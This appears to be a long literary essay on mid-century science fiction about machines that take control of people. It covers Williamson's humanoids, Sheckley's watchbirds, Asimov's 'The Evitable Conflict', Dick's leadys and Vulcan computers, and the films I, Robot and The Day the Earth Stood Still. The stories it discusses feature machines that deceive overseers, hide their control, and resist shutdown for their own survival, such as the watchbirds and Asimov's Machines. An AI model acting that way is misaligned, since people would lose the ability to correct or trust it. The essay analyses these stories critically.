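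By the humanoids' own standard this is a complete success, because Sledge is no longer sick, frightened or miserable. Any record they keep of accidents, crimes or complaints would show an improvement on each planet they reach, so they will never find a reason to think they have made a mistake.

Critics have mostly compared the story with earlier robot fiction. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts the old fear that robots will try to destroy their makers with the subtler danger of robots that are eager to help. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard reads the story as a second look at Asimov's robots, whose First Law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm.

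### The bomb and the crib

Williamson (1908–2006) gave two explanations of the story's origin in an interview at his New Mexico home in the mid-1980s, published as Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). The first was the atomic bomb. He said he wrote the story immediately after the war, out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. The second was a fragment he had kept of an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, cold, gravity and radiation that would hurt a man. When he reread it, he was struck by how inferior people are to machines in many ways. His notes gave the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

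The story's atomic bomb is Sledge's first discovery, a way of splitting atoms that leads to a war and the ruin of a planet. But that war is over long before the story opens, and the threat to Two Rivers is the remedy for it. A reader in 1947 who hoped that some incorruptible authority would take charge of atomic weapons could have found this more troubling than another story about the weapons themselves.

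The other explanation was his childhood. Williamson spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, bears and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it long after he needed to get out and crawl. He felt overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them", which he told McCaffery left him with "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection".

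He said he saw the connection only when he looked back at the story much later. Some caution is reasonable, because he was recalling a story from about forty years earlier and a crib he could hardly have remembered. He had also spent two separate years in psychoanalysis and still called himself a Freudian, so he was inclined to look for such explanations. But the crib does fit the story very well. His mother was right to worry about the scorpions, which really were on the floor, just as the humanoids are right about the dangers of traffic.

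Williamson told McCaffery that human aggression is inherited, that aggressive people now have nuclear weapons, and that total freedom can be as dangerous as total control. Sledge's reasons for building the humanoids are therefore close to Williamson's own opinions, which may be why Williamson portrays him so sympathetically.

### A sequel with a disputed ending

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands ..." without consulting John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. After buying the story, Campbell suggested that Williamson look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was running experiments on telepathy and similar powers at Duke University. The idea that people might develop such powers intrigued Campbell. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was, as he put it, "halfway persuaded" for a few days.

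The result was a novel-length sequel, which *Astounding Science Fiction* began to serialize in March 1948 as "... And Searching Mind". That title completes the phrase begun by the title of the first story. The sequel came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949.

The novel is set about ninety years later on another planet. Clay Forester, a government physicist, is in charge of a secret rhodomagnetic weapon meant for a war with a neighbouring group of planets. The humanoids arrive, stop his research and forbid tobacco, alcohol and unsupervised sex. When his wife, Ruth, complains that she is bored, they give her a drug that wipes out much of her mind and makes her happy. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers. One of them, a girl called Jane Carter, can teleport across the universe, and she and Forester travel to Wing IV to change the Prime Directive.

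Psychic powers don't defeat the humanoids, though some summaries say they do and McCaffery's question to Williamson assumed the same. Forester's former clerk, Frank Ironsmith, is helping the humanoids build a second brain that uses psychic forces. Forester finds that his own new powers don't work for hateful or destructive purposes. The inventor of the humanoids, whom Williamson renamed Mansfield without explanation, is still alive and gently defends what they have done. Forester isn't convinced, so the humanoids treat his mind against his will. He wakes thirty years later, sees no reason to resist any more, and learns that Jane is going to the Andromeda galaxy to choose new planets for people and humanoids to settle.

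This can be read as a reconciliation. The man who resisted the humanoids was a weapons designer with a good deal of hatred in him, and he wakes to an active peace, with new powers and a new galaxy to explore. Ruth has her mind back, though she has left him for Ironsmith. In its review of *The Humanoids*, Kirkus Reviews found that the novel puts "a more hopeful complexion on matters" than the original story does.

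Williamson told McCaffery that he intended the humanoids to acquire psychic powers and brainwash everybody completely. The book would then end tragically, from the viewpoint of people "who had been brainwashed into thinking they were happy". He said he saw reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers interpreted the ending the same way. He considered the ending ambiguous and not completely successful, and tried an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

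The disagreement probably comes from the point of view. In the first story, Underhill sees Sledge before and after the operation, so the reader can see how it changed him. The novel follows Forester through his own treatment. He would be equally contented afterward whether the humanoids were right or had merely removed his ability to object, and there is no untreated observer like Underhill to tell the reader which is true.

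### The watchbirds

At the start of Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, February 1953; Project Gutenberg, 2009), the United States government wants only to prevent murder. Scientists have found that most people who are about to kill give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. The watchbirds, small flying machines, detect these signs from the air, swoop down and knock the attacker over with an electric shock.

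Without learning circuits, the watchbirds would stop only about seventy per cent of murders, because some killers don't show the signs. So the makers let the machines learn. Each watchbird looks for new ways to recognize murder and immediately sends what it finds to all the others, and nobody monitors them. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, feels that a machine shouldn't make decisions that rightfully belong to people. Macintyre, his chief engineer, tells him that a watchbird has no more will of its own than a thermometer.

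Macintyre is right about that, and he thinks it makes the watchbirds safe. He recites the definition of murder built into their circuits, an act of violence that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism" by another living organism. He calls them foolproof. The first week's reports are wonderful, and violent crime falls by half and then by half again.

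The watchbirds then extend the definition in roughly this order.

| Step | What the watchbirds stop | What now counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A frightened thief about to shoot a grocer | Murder in the ordinary sense |
| 2 | A hired killer who feels nothing | Murder without the bodily signs |
| 3 | A slaughterhouse worker | Killing animals for food |
| 4 | An execution in the electric chair | Killing that the law permits |
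| 5 | A farmer whipping his horse | Hurting without killing |
| 6 | Hunters and fishermen | Killing wild animals and fish |
| 7 | An old man swatting a fly | Killing insects |
| 8 | An engineer turning off a watchbird | Stopping a watchbird |
| 9 | A surgeon making an incision | Cutting a patient to save him |
| 10 | A driver switching off his engine | Stopping any machine |
| 11 | Farmers ploughing | Breaking the surface of the Earth |
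| 12 | Farmers harvesting, rabbits eating vegetables | Killing plants, even when animals do it |

Some readers would welcome the early changes. Plenty of people oppose the death penalty, and few would side with the man whipping his horse. Gelsen reacts to the slaughterhouse incident by telling the meat packers to mechanize, since he never liked that business. He decides that the circuits need a little adjustment and goes back to his paperwork. By the time the fishermen are calling, officials in Washington want the watchbirds shut down.

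The eighth step makes this impossible. The watchbirds have no central control, and people can turn them off only one at a time, when they come in for weekly repairs. One manufacturer turns off about a quarter of his birds this way. The rest notice that their companions have stopped functioning, conclude that watchbirds are living organisms, and stop coming in. Unlike Sledge's machines, which he deliberately protected from interference, the watchbirds are protected by accident, through the same definition that protects everyone else.

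The watchbirds then begin to kill deliberately. They had killed before, when the hired gunman kept getting up and when the old man's weak heart failed, but now they act on an instruction that lets them kill a murderer if all other means have failed. They conclude that mild shocks aren't working because they have recorded an enormous rise in murder since they started work. That rise comes from their own definition of murder, which now treats every farmer and spider as a suspected murderer. Ordinary homicide has also risen, by fifty per cent, because the birds are too busy guarding cars and flies to prevent it. People are also starving, which the watchbirds ignore because starvation involves no act of violence.

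Macintyre's explanation is that "we ought to have qualified the conditions", meaning they should have told the machines that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen answers that people would first have to know what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds. His second point is weak, because a perfect definition of murder wouldn't stop murderers. His first is better, because even the law doesn't define murder precisely enough to settle every case. It lists exceptions, such as self-defence, but a judge or jury usually has months to decide whether a particular killing fits one of them, while a watchbird has to decide in a fraction of a second.

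### The Hawks

The watchbirds would wear out in six months to a year. Gelsen urges the government and the other manufacturers to wait, to admit that they were wrong and to stop using machines "as judges and teachers and fathers". The meeting nearly turns into a riot, and the government's representative tells him that refusing to co-operate will be treason.

The others have a point. Doctors can't operate, farmers can't harvest, and Gelsen himself has asked what everyone will eat in six months. He may be right about machines, but his proposal would lead to famine.

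The makers build Hawks instead, faster and better-armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. The idea comes from Macintyre's chance remark about a germ that killed most of Australia's rabbits. The germ was useful because it attacked only rabbits, so the comparison is a poor one. The Hawks have better learning circuits than the watchbirds, but they have no remote control, which would be too slow, and no circuits to restrict them, because there isn't time. The makers have again given a machine a broad purpose, let it work out the details and kept no way to call it back.

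Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and suggests designing something to hunt the Hawks. Macintyre has no real answer. The story ends as a Hawk that has learned to kill one kind of living organism discovers other kinds.

### A fixed rule and a moving definition

The two stories are similar, but Wiener's distinction between literal machines and learning ones fits them fairly well. University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* attributes the disaster to literal-mindedness combined with learning, rather than to taking orders literally alone.

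The humanoids always follow the same rule, which is to keep people from harm, and a thousand more planets would only give them more people to protect. The rule does damage because it has no limit. It sets no threshold below which the humanoids should ignore a risk, and it gives no weight to anything people might accept a risk for, such as a job or a drive in the country. Making the humanoids cleverer wouldn't help, because they already apply the rule perfectly.

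The watchbirds' purpose, to stop murder, never changes, but their definition of murder expands until it includes mowing a lawn. Each expansion follows from the one before, and no human approves any of them. Unlike the humanoids, the watchbirds also fail at their job, since there is more murder at the end of the story than at the beginning.

The distinction isn't exact. The humanoids widen "harm" to include unhappiness, though they have apparently done this before they reach Two Rivers. The watchbirds' definition was too wide from the start, because it protected any "living organism" when the makers were thinking of people, so a careful reader of Macintyre's five conditions could have predicted what happens at the slaughterhouse.

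But that reader would have had trouble predicting the car or the radio, because those depend on the watchbirds first deciding that they are alive, which they do only because somebody tried to turn them off. Sledge could in principle have found his mistake before he built anything, by asking what a machine would have to forbid to guard everyone from all harm. Gelsen's engineers would have had to keep checking what the watchbirds counted as murder after launch, and they would have needed a way to bring them down.

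## How could machines take control without people noticing?

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in June 1950, four machines run the world's economy, but most people think of them as advisers. It is probably the best-known story of concealed control. Most of it is a conversation by a fire between a politician and an elderly scientist. In the stories about the humanoids and the watchbirds, by contrast, everyone knows that machines are giving the orders, because the humanoids open a showroom and the watchbirds knock people down in the street.

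### The Three Laws

Asimov (1920–1992), an American biochemist and writer, began writing about robots at twenty, partly because the existing stories bored him. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on information technology, quotes his complaint about the robot-revolt plot, which he called a "dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov's robots are industrial products with safety features. He first set these out as the Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942):

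1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws are ranked, so a robot will refuse a command to hurt someone, but it will walk into a furnace to save a life or because somebody tells it to. Many of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950), the collection that ends with "The Evitable Conflict", are puzzles in which a robot behaves strangely and somebody, often Susan Calvin, has to work out how the laws caused it. Calvin is a robopsychologist at the company that makes the robots, and she says she likes them considerably better than human beings.

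### Small errors in a perfect economy

The year is 2052, and a world government has divided the Earth into four Regions, each with its own Machine, a giant calculating brain that obeys the Three Laws. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, invites Calvin to his study and tells her that Europe once fought over whether the Habsburgs or the Bourbons should dominate it, and whether it should be Catholic or Protestant. Everyone thought that only force could settle these questions, but no war ever did, and eventually people stopped caring. He says the twentieth century's quarrel over economic systems was more dangerous because of atomic weapons, but robots and space travel arrived in time to make it unimportant.

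In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines are supposed to prevent the next conflict. They have abolished famine, shortages and unemployment, which leaves people much less to fight about. They have no police or missiles, and Byerley says they cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow the instructions because they benefit from doing so.

Now the Machines seem to be making mistakes. In the East, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of output to nearly a tenth of one per cent, which is still tiny but almost a hundred times as much. Byerley has toured the four Regions to find out why.

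| What went wrong | Usual explanation | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| World Steel made 20,000 long tons too much | None, since it was only a few days' world demand at most | The directors, five of whom oppose the Machines |
| The Mexican Canal fell two months behind | An engineer forgot to allow for heavy rain | Francisco Villafranca, who resigned rather than take a junior post |
| The Almaden mercury mines produced too little | The owners may have ignored the Machine | Consolidated Cinnabar, which is selling the mines to Spaniards |
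| An iodine plant failed | A more efficient rival opened in the same city | Rama Vrasayana, who now works for the rival on lower pay |
| Yeast vats at Tientsin shut down | Tastes in yeast foods are hard to predict | A few thousand workers |

The people in charge are not worried. Ching Hso-lin, who runs the East, cheerfully calls his job a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. Lincoln Ngoma in the Tropics considers the Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without. Madame Szegeczowska in Europe finds depending on the Machine restful after seven thousand years of war. Hiram Mackenzie in the North, who knows some robotics, says that it is "only a tool after all".

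No human can check whether the Machines are right. A team of mathematicians spent years designing a brain, then used it to design a better one, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. Vincent Silver, the manufacturer's head of research, tells Byerley that nobody can now inspect the result. When Byerley gave a Machine its own decision about steel and the actual outcome, and asked it to account for the difference, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

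Byerley concludes that the Machines' advice is good and that somebody is ignoring it. Silver says the Machines can't be faulty, and Mackenzie says people can't feed them false data. A Machine given an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa would compare the figure with its other data and reject it. Members of the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking orders from the Machines, turn up in nearly every case, so Byerley suspects the Society. He plans to ban it, dismiss its members, and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they don't belong. American readers in 1950 would have recognized the idea, since governments and universities were demanding similar oaths about Communism from their employees.

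### Calvin's inference

Calvin tells him that the plan won't work because the Society can't really disobey the Machines. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine uses that as data for the next problem. Suppose a manager always produces ten per cent more than the Machine recommends. If the right amount is 1,100 tons, the Machine can recommend 1,000, and the manager will produce 1,100 while believing that he has defied it. This works only if he is predictable, and a manager who tossed a coin would cause more trouble.

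If the Machines are neither faulty nor misinformed, and nobody can disobey them, then the errors must be deliberate. Calvin explains them by reinterpreting the First Law:

1. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the law means that no Machine may harm humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity most.
3. The likeliest cause of serious disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
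4. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, for humanity's sake, against people who want to get rid of them.
5. People would be unhappy and humiliated if they knew this, which is also a harm, so the Machines must hide it.

The Third Law ranked a robot's own survival below obedience, but by the end of this argument the First Law requires the Machines to survive, so their survival outranks obedience. When the head of the world government asked a Machine to explain itself, it declined. Calvin thinks some of the old protection remains, because a Machine can harm a person only slightly (Vrasayana, for example, still has a job) and only to save a greater number.

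The first step needs more support than Calvin gives it. The First Law protects "a human being" and has no rule for when a robot may sacrifice one person's interests to those of many. A machine that plans for billions needs such a rule, since almost any economic decision leaves somebody worse off. But nobody seems to have written or agreed to one, and Calvin simply says that this is what the law becomes.

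Her evidence is also thin, and she admits that she is guessing. Many members of the Society run large companies, so industrial trouble will often involve one of them even if the Machines have no plan. The Tientsin case doesn't fit her pattern, because Asimov never connects the workers there with the Society, and she leaves it out of her explanation. She takes the Machine's reply to Byerley as a refusal to explain, but a malfunctioning Machine might have given the same reply. Her theory makes one testable prediction, that Byerley will run into trouble repeatedly if he moves against the Society, but the story ends before he can try.

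The need for secrecy is hard to reconcile with the rest of *I, Robot*, in which Calvin tells the whole story to a reporter five years later. If the knowledge would harm humanity, the Machines should have stopped her, though perhaps they calculated that people would not mind.

Byerley may be a concealed ruler too. In "Evidence" (1946), the story just before this one in the book, a political opponent claims that he is a robot. Byerley disproves it by hitting a man in public, and Calvin declares him human. She then tells him privately that a robot could hit a man who was only another robot. She also says that a robot would make the best civil executive, and that it would leave office after a decent term because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had ruled them. She later attributes the same reason for secrecy to the Machines. If her suspicion is correct, the character who objects most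 strongly to what the Machines are doing is a robot.

### Did people ever control their future?

Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never really had any, because people were always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines do understand these forces, so she concludes that every conflict is now "evitable", or avoidable, and that only the Machines are inevitable.

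There is some truth in this. A miner who lost his job in the Depression of the 1930s had no more control over it than over the weather, and he might well have preferred a Machine that kept him in work. But the Machines steer people and lie to them, which a blind force cannot do. A drought doesn't single out the farmers who complain about it or change when they dig a well. People who study droughts usually get better at living with them, but the Machines study people in return and adjust to whatever they do.

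Villafranca's case shows why the Machine's lying matters. After the cave-in on the canal, in which nobody died as far as Ngoma remembers, Villafranca insisted that the Machine had first given him a different answer and that he had followed it. Ngoma didn't believe him, because the Machine's later answer showed that he had made a mistake and because a member of the Society would naturally blame the Machine. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him bad figures, let the cut collapse, and then produced good figures as false evidence that he had been careless.

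Secrecy also makes it impossible for people to correct the Machines. Calvin doesn't know what kind of society they are leading humanity toward. She says it could be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanization, a rigid caste system or anarchy, and she thinks the Machines would prefer not to tell anyone because people would fight the change. People can't object to a caste system, for example, if they don't know the Machines are creating one. Calvin trusts the Machines to know what is good for people because they obey the First Law, but she also says they now obey a different version of it from the one their makers wrote.

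The four Machines don't compete, so none of them gains by exposing another's deception, and each assumes that the other three are working correctly. Human governments lied about wars and companies lied about their products, but they had rivals who gained by exposing them. Calvin could have defended the Machines better by saying that human rulers had always deceived people too, though this difference weakens that defence.

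According to a March 2026 retelling in Deseret News, Calvin calls the outcome wonderful, Byerley calls it horrible, and Asimov leaves readers to decide. The original slightly favors Calvin, who answers Byerley's "How horrible!" with "Perhaps how wonderful!" and has the last word. Her "perhaps" still leaves room for doubt, as may the fire in Byerley's study, which goes out as soon as she finishes.

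In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his study of science fiction, Stanisław Lem, who wrote *Golem XIV*, praised the central idea as valuable for thinking about the real future. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in the Polish journal *Tekstualia*, notes that Lem elsewhere stressed that machines bear little resemblance to people in construction or function. The Machines fit that view better than most of Asimov's robots, since Calvin says they have no personality.

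In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned Calvin's inference into a formal rule, the Zeroth Law, which says that a robot may not harm humanity or let it come to harm by doing nothing. A robot may break the other three laws to follow it. Giskard, a robot who acts on the new law, is less confident than Calvin, and his uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity destroys his brain.

### The planned economy

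In an essay for Troynovant, William H. Stoddard reads both Asimov's Machines and Williamson's humanoids as images of the planned economy. Governments took over much more of daily life in the first half of the twentieth century, and Americans disagreed about this in much the same way that Asimov and Williamson disagreed about machines. Liberals saw government agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought the agencies used public welfare as an excuse to take away people's choices. Stoddard at first thought the analogy was his own, but when he reread the stories he found that both writers had made it explicit.

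Stoddard reads Asimov's Machines as making socialism work because they can do the calculations. In his reading, the executives who want to make their own decisions are parasites, and the Machines humanely neutralize them. He compares the humanoids' takeover of every business to the old socialist programme of expropriating the expropriators. He also notes that an opponent of the humanoids in the sequel speaks of the dignity and rights of each individual, as opponents of socialism did.

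The reading suits Williamson very well and Asimov less well. Byerley says that the followers of Adam Smith and Karl Marx both had to adapt, and ended up with almost the same system. It no longer matters who owns the factories, because any sensible owner would run them as the Machines advise. But owners still exist: Vrasayana loses to a competitor, and Spanish investors are buying the mercury mines. These surviving markets help the Machines hide their control. A government planner who wanted to close Vrasayana's factory would probably have to sign an order, whereas the Machine only has to let a rival open and fail to warn Vrasayana.

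Asimov also included a good argument against central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the practical knowledge scattered among millions of people. Mackenzie makes a similar point about cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, perhaps listening to it crackle, and touching it with their tongues. They can't explain how they decide, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them. The ultimate good of humanity is presumably even harder to measure than the quality of cotton, but Calvin ignores this difficulty when she says that the Machines know what it is.

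### The war that had already ended

The robots in Philip K. Dick's *The Defenders* hide what they are doing more simply, by controlling the news. *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed the story in January 1953, a month before "Watchbird". It opens eight years into a nuclear war. Americans and Russians live deep underground and build weapons, while robots called leadys (Dick's spelling) fight on the radioactive surface. Don Taylor, who helps to plan the war, reads over breakfast that his side has bombed Moscow again and feels proud. His wife, Mary, can't bear to watch the films of ruined cities.

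An officer called Franks discovers that a leady, one of the robots, isn't radioactive even though it has just come from the surface. When he arranges to go up and look, the leadys report an enormous Soviet attack, which his colleague Moss recognizes as a fake. Franks, Moss and Taylor go up anyway, and twelve armed soldiers follow. The leadys warn them about radiation and surround them to send them back, but the robots' makers have forbidden them to hurt people, so the soldiers can shoot them without much danger.

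At dawn the men hear a rooster and see a green valley full of trees and farmhouses. The war stopped as soon as people went underground. Since then the leadys have destroyed each shipment of weapons as it came up, repaired the cities, and photographed a table-top model of a ruined San Francisco to show the people below.

One of the leadys explains why. People built them to fight the war, so they first looked for its purpose, and found none except possibly in human needs. They believe that an ageing culture turns against itself, and that it survives by directing its hatred at outsiders. In their view, the only major division left is between the two halves of the world, and people will be ready for a single culture once that hatred wears out. Until then, the leadys let people go on hating each other where they can't do any damage. They say that people who learned the truth too early would want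 to continue the war.

Within minutes of learning that there is no war, Franks whispers that the Soviets don't know it yet, and that a hundred good men could take over again. But the leadys have already sealed the shaft with heat bombs. When he orders them away from the entrance, their leader says "As you wish" and they step aside, but solid metal blocks the way. Some Russians arrive who have been stranded on the surface since their own people broke through several months earlier. After some hostility, they invite the Americans to share their village.

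Much like the First Law, the leadys' rule about human life stops them from shooting anyone but not from deceiving the whole human race or sealing it in. The evidence for their theory is also mixed. Mary is sick of the war, and the two stranded groups are laughing together soon after they meet. But Taylor still enjoys the bombing of Moscow, and the Soviets underground are digging desperately to start the fighting again. The leadys may be partly to blame, because it is hard to stop hating an enemy who appears to attack every day. Their peace is also hard on the people below, who work in factories, eat synthetic food and live between metal walls. Mary calls this dying slowly, "like vermin in the ground".

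Unlike the Machines, the leadys intend to give up their power. They call themselves caretakers and look after the gardens and water mains for the owners' return. Their secret is also much easier to discover. A single robot that isn't radioactive exposes it, while Calvin can only guess what the Machines are doing.

Dick expanded the story into a novel, *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), in which a human elite runs the hoax and lives on large estates while everyone else works underground. The novel makes the leadys' method look worse, because rulers who want land can use false news of a war as effectively as rulers who want peace, and the people underground cannot tell which kind they have.

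### V.I.K.I. comes into the open

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) borrows the Three Laws and several of Asimov's characters, and replaces the Machines with V.I.K.I., the robot company's central computer. V.I.K.I. decides, much as the Machines do in Calvin's account, that the laws require it to protect humanity as a whole, and that people who wage wars and poison the Earth can't be left to protect themselves. At first it works in secret while a Chicago detective investigates a suspicious death. Then it takes control of the newest household robots, which order people to stay indoors and attack those who resist.

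Asimov's Machines are willing to make a man lose his factory, but V.I.K.I. is willing to let people die, which makes it much more like Colossus. The film also has Susan Calvin oppose the machine. She tells V.I.K.I. that it is breaking the Three Laws, and it replies that its understanding of them has evolved. Asimov's Calvin defends the Machines with a similar argument.

Open force suits an action film, and it also gives the human characters a chance to fight back. Once robots are marching through the streets in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, people know what they are fighting, and the heroes destroy V.I.K.I. by injecting microscopic machines into its brain. Asimov's Byerley has no clear target, because all he has is a few late deliveries and a theory he can't confirm.

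## Why would people hand power to machines on purpose?

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a group of planets has chosen to give robots power over war, so the robots don't have to deceive or defeat anybody to get it. An ambassador comes to Washington to explain the arrangement. In stories like this, people hand over power for the sensible reason that they trust a machine more than they trust each other.

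### A police force that nobody can dismiss

The ambassador, Klaatu, looks human and lands in a flying saucer with a huge robot called Gort. Within minutes, a nervous soldier shoots Klaatu. Gort melts the army's weapons and tanks, hurting nobody, until Klaatu orders him to stop. Klaatu asks to speak to all the world's governments together, but they can't agree on where to meet. He slips out of hospital, takes a room in a boarding house, and persuades a physicist called Barnhardt to gather the world's scientists instead. To show his power, Klaatu cuts off electricity almost everywhere for half an hour, sparing hospitals and aircraft in flight. Soldiers then shoot him dead on his way to the meeting. Gort recovers his body and revives him so that he can address the scientists.

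TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* describes how Hollywood's censors told the screenwriter, Edmund H. North, that Klaatu could not come back to life because only God could raise the dead. North answered that the film had no logical conclusion without Klaatu's final speech. They compromised by making the revival temporary.

In the speech, Klaatu says that the planets have an organisation for their mutual protection, and that the test of any such authority is the police force behind it. "For our policemen we created a race of robots," he says in the passage that Scientific American quotes. The robots patrol in ships like his. The planets have given them absolute and irrevocable power in matters of aggression, and the robots act automatically at the first sign of violence. The planets now have no armies and spend their time on more profitable things. Klaatu says the system works, though he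 doesn't claim it is perfect.

Klaatu doesn't explain why the robots' power has to be irrevocable, but the reason seems clear. A planet that could withdraw from the arrangement would do so before attacking a neighbour. If the planets could revoke the power together, they would have to bargain again over who controls the robots. Klaatu's people gave up control because any of them might become the aggressor, whereas the makers of Colossus did so to keep an enemy from frightening them into standing down.

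*The Day the Earth Stood Still* defends something much stronger than the United Nations, although Scientific American calls the film a "thinly veiled defense" of the recently formed organization. In 1951 the United Nations had no permanent force of its own, and any of five governments could veto action against itself. Klaatu's arrangement is closer to what the post-war campaigners for world government wanted, except that they expected people rather than robots to run it.

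Klaatu says the planets have lost no freedom except the freedom to act irresponsibly, and he compares the robots to the policemen that people's ancestors hired. The comparison understates the robots' power. The planets can't dismiss them the way a town can dismiss its police. Police can also arrest a burglar without harming his neighbors, but Klaatu's robots can destroy a planet, including everyone on it who opposed the war.

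It is also unclear how automatic the robots are. According to Scifist's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2020), they obey no masters and cannot be turned off. But Gort stops melting weapons when Klaatu tells him to. After Klaatu's death, Gort kills two guards, and Helen Benson, a secretary, has to stop him with the words "Klaatu barada nikto", which Klaatu taught her in case Gort tried to destroy the Earth. Perhaps Gort takes orders in small matters and makes the final decision about aggression himself, but Helen can still stop him even though his power is supposed to be irrevocable.

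### The Earth's choice

As far as the audience knows, Klaatu's planets agreed to the arrangement without anyone threatening them. But Earth must either join them and live in peace or continue as it is and face obliteration.

A planet can give away power only over itself, so the agreement among Klaatu's planets doesn't entitle the robots to rule the Earth. Klaatu instead appeals to self-defence. People now have atomic bombs and are beginning to build rockets, and he says that how they run their own planet is no concern of his unless they threaten to carry their violence elsewhere. Most people would accept that a planet may defend itself against an attack, but killing everyone on Earth because a few governments are making threats is harder to accept.

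Klaatu's terms are also vague. He says the Earth's domestic affairs don't matter, which would let the Americans and the Soviets go on fighting each other as long as they stayed on Earth. But he also says that aggression by any group anywhere is intolerable, and that the Earth must change its present course. People who wanted to comply couldn't tell whether the Korean War, then under way, counted.

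Nobody in his audience can accept the offer. He is speaking to scientists, with soldiers and police looking on, because the governments wouldn't meet. He says he will wait for an answer, then flies off without setting a deadline or saying who should reply. The planets that made the handover presumably had some way of agreeing to it, which Earth lacks.

### "I am the master"

None of this is in the story the film is based on, Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master", which *Astounding* published in 1940. In the story, the ambassador has time to say only "I am Klaatu, and this is Gnut" before a madman shoots him from a tree. The robot, Gnut, stops moving. The Smithsonian Institution builds a new wing around him and the ship, and scientists attack him with electricity, heat, acid and rays to make sure he will never work again.

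Cliff Sutherland, a photographer, compares two pictures taken a day apart and sees that Gnut's foot has moved. He hides in the museum overnight to watch. Gnut has been making living creatures from recordings of their voices, among them a mockingbird, a gorilla and two copies of the man who recorded the museum's lecture. All of them die within minutes. Gnut is practising so that he can recreate Klaatu, whose few words the television crews had recorded. The new Klaatu also dies, because the recording has flaws, but Cliff suggests that Gnut could correct for them with the original equipment, and gets it for him. As they part, Cliff asks Gnut to tell his master that the Earth is sorry, and Gnut replies that Cliff has misunderstood and that he, Gnut, is the master.

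Bates hints at this a few pages earlier. The dying Klaatu mentions "your civilization ... and Gnut's", Cliff adds "And yours", and Klaatu only repeats "And Gnut's". Cliff misses the hint because, like everyone else in the story, he has assumed that the human-looking one must be in charge.

Gnut doesn't threaten anybody and has no interest in human wars. Bates doesn't describe how robots became masters on Gnut's world, so there may never have been a handover. The word "master" is also hard to interpret, since Gnut grieves for Klaatu and goes to great trouble to bring him back. Fantasy Literature's *Farewell to the Master by Harry Bates* finds that the story and the film have different messages, but that both are meant to challenge humanity's high opinion of itself.

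The film keeps more of Bates's story than it seems to. In both versions, the army seals the robot in clear plastic, he melts his way out, and he revives Klaatu only for a while. The film also keeps Bates's twist, but North changes it by making the robots' power a policy and giving a reason for it. Gort looks like a bodyguard until the last few minutes, when Klaatu explains that robots like him have absolute power over Klaatu's own people.

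### The Lisbon Laws

Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) gives the most detailed and least flattering account of a handover in these works. Dick sent the first version to his agent in April 1953, three months after *Galaxy* printed "The Defenders". That version came out as a novella in 1956, and he later expanded it into a short novel.

The novel is set in 2029, a generation after a third world war. An organisation called Unity runs the Earth, and a computer called Vulcan 3 decides its policy. In a classroom scene, reprinted in odd.blog's *The Lisbon Laws*, a teacher explains how this happened. Vulcan 1 dates from 1970, Vulcan 2 from 1975 and Vulcan 3 from the war. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had all built great computers and used them as advisers. In 1993 representatives of all seventy nations met in Lisbon and gave the machines absolute power over national governments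 "in the determination of top-level policy". The teacher calls this the most important legislation in five hundred years.

Jason Dill, Unity's Managing Director, visits the school and gives the class the argument for handing power to machines. He says the nations had to submit to a common authority, and to do so realistically, unlike in the "idealistic" days of the United Nations. In his account, machines could be that authority because they were free of "the poisoning bias of self-interest" and could make the objective calculations that people only aspired to.

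This argument is better than it may sound after the humanoids and Colossus. A country will more readily accept a ruling against it if it believes the judge has nothing to gain. Governments also had some experience of the machines from the advisory period. But good advice from that period is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments could still reject the worst suggestions, which nobody was supposed to do after 1993.

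### What Vulcan 3 doesn't know

Vulcan 3 makes the decisions, but it relies on people for information, and Dill controls what it receives. Dill is loyal to the older Vulcan 2, which he still consults although it no longer sets policy. On its advice, he hides from Vulcan 3 the existence of the Healers, a revolutionary movement trying to overthrow Unity. Vulcan 2 fears that its successor would order the Healers' mass execution if it knew about them.

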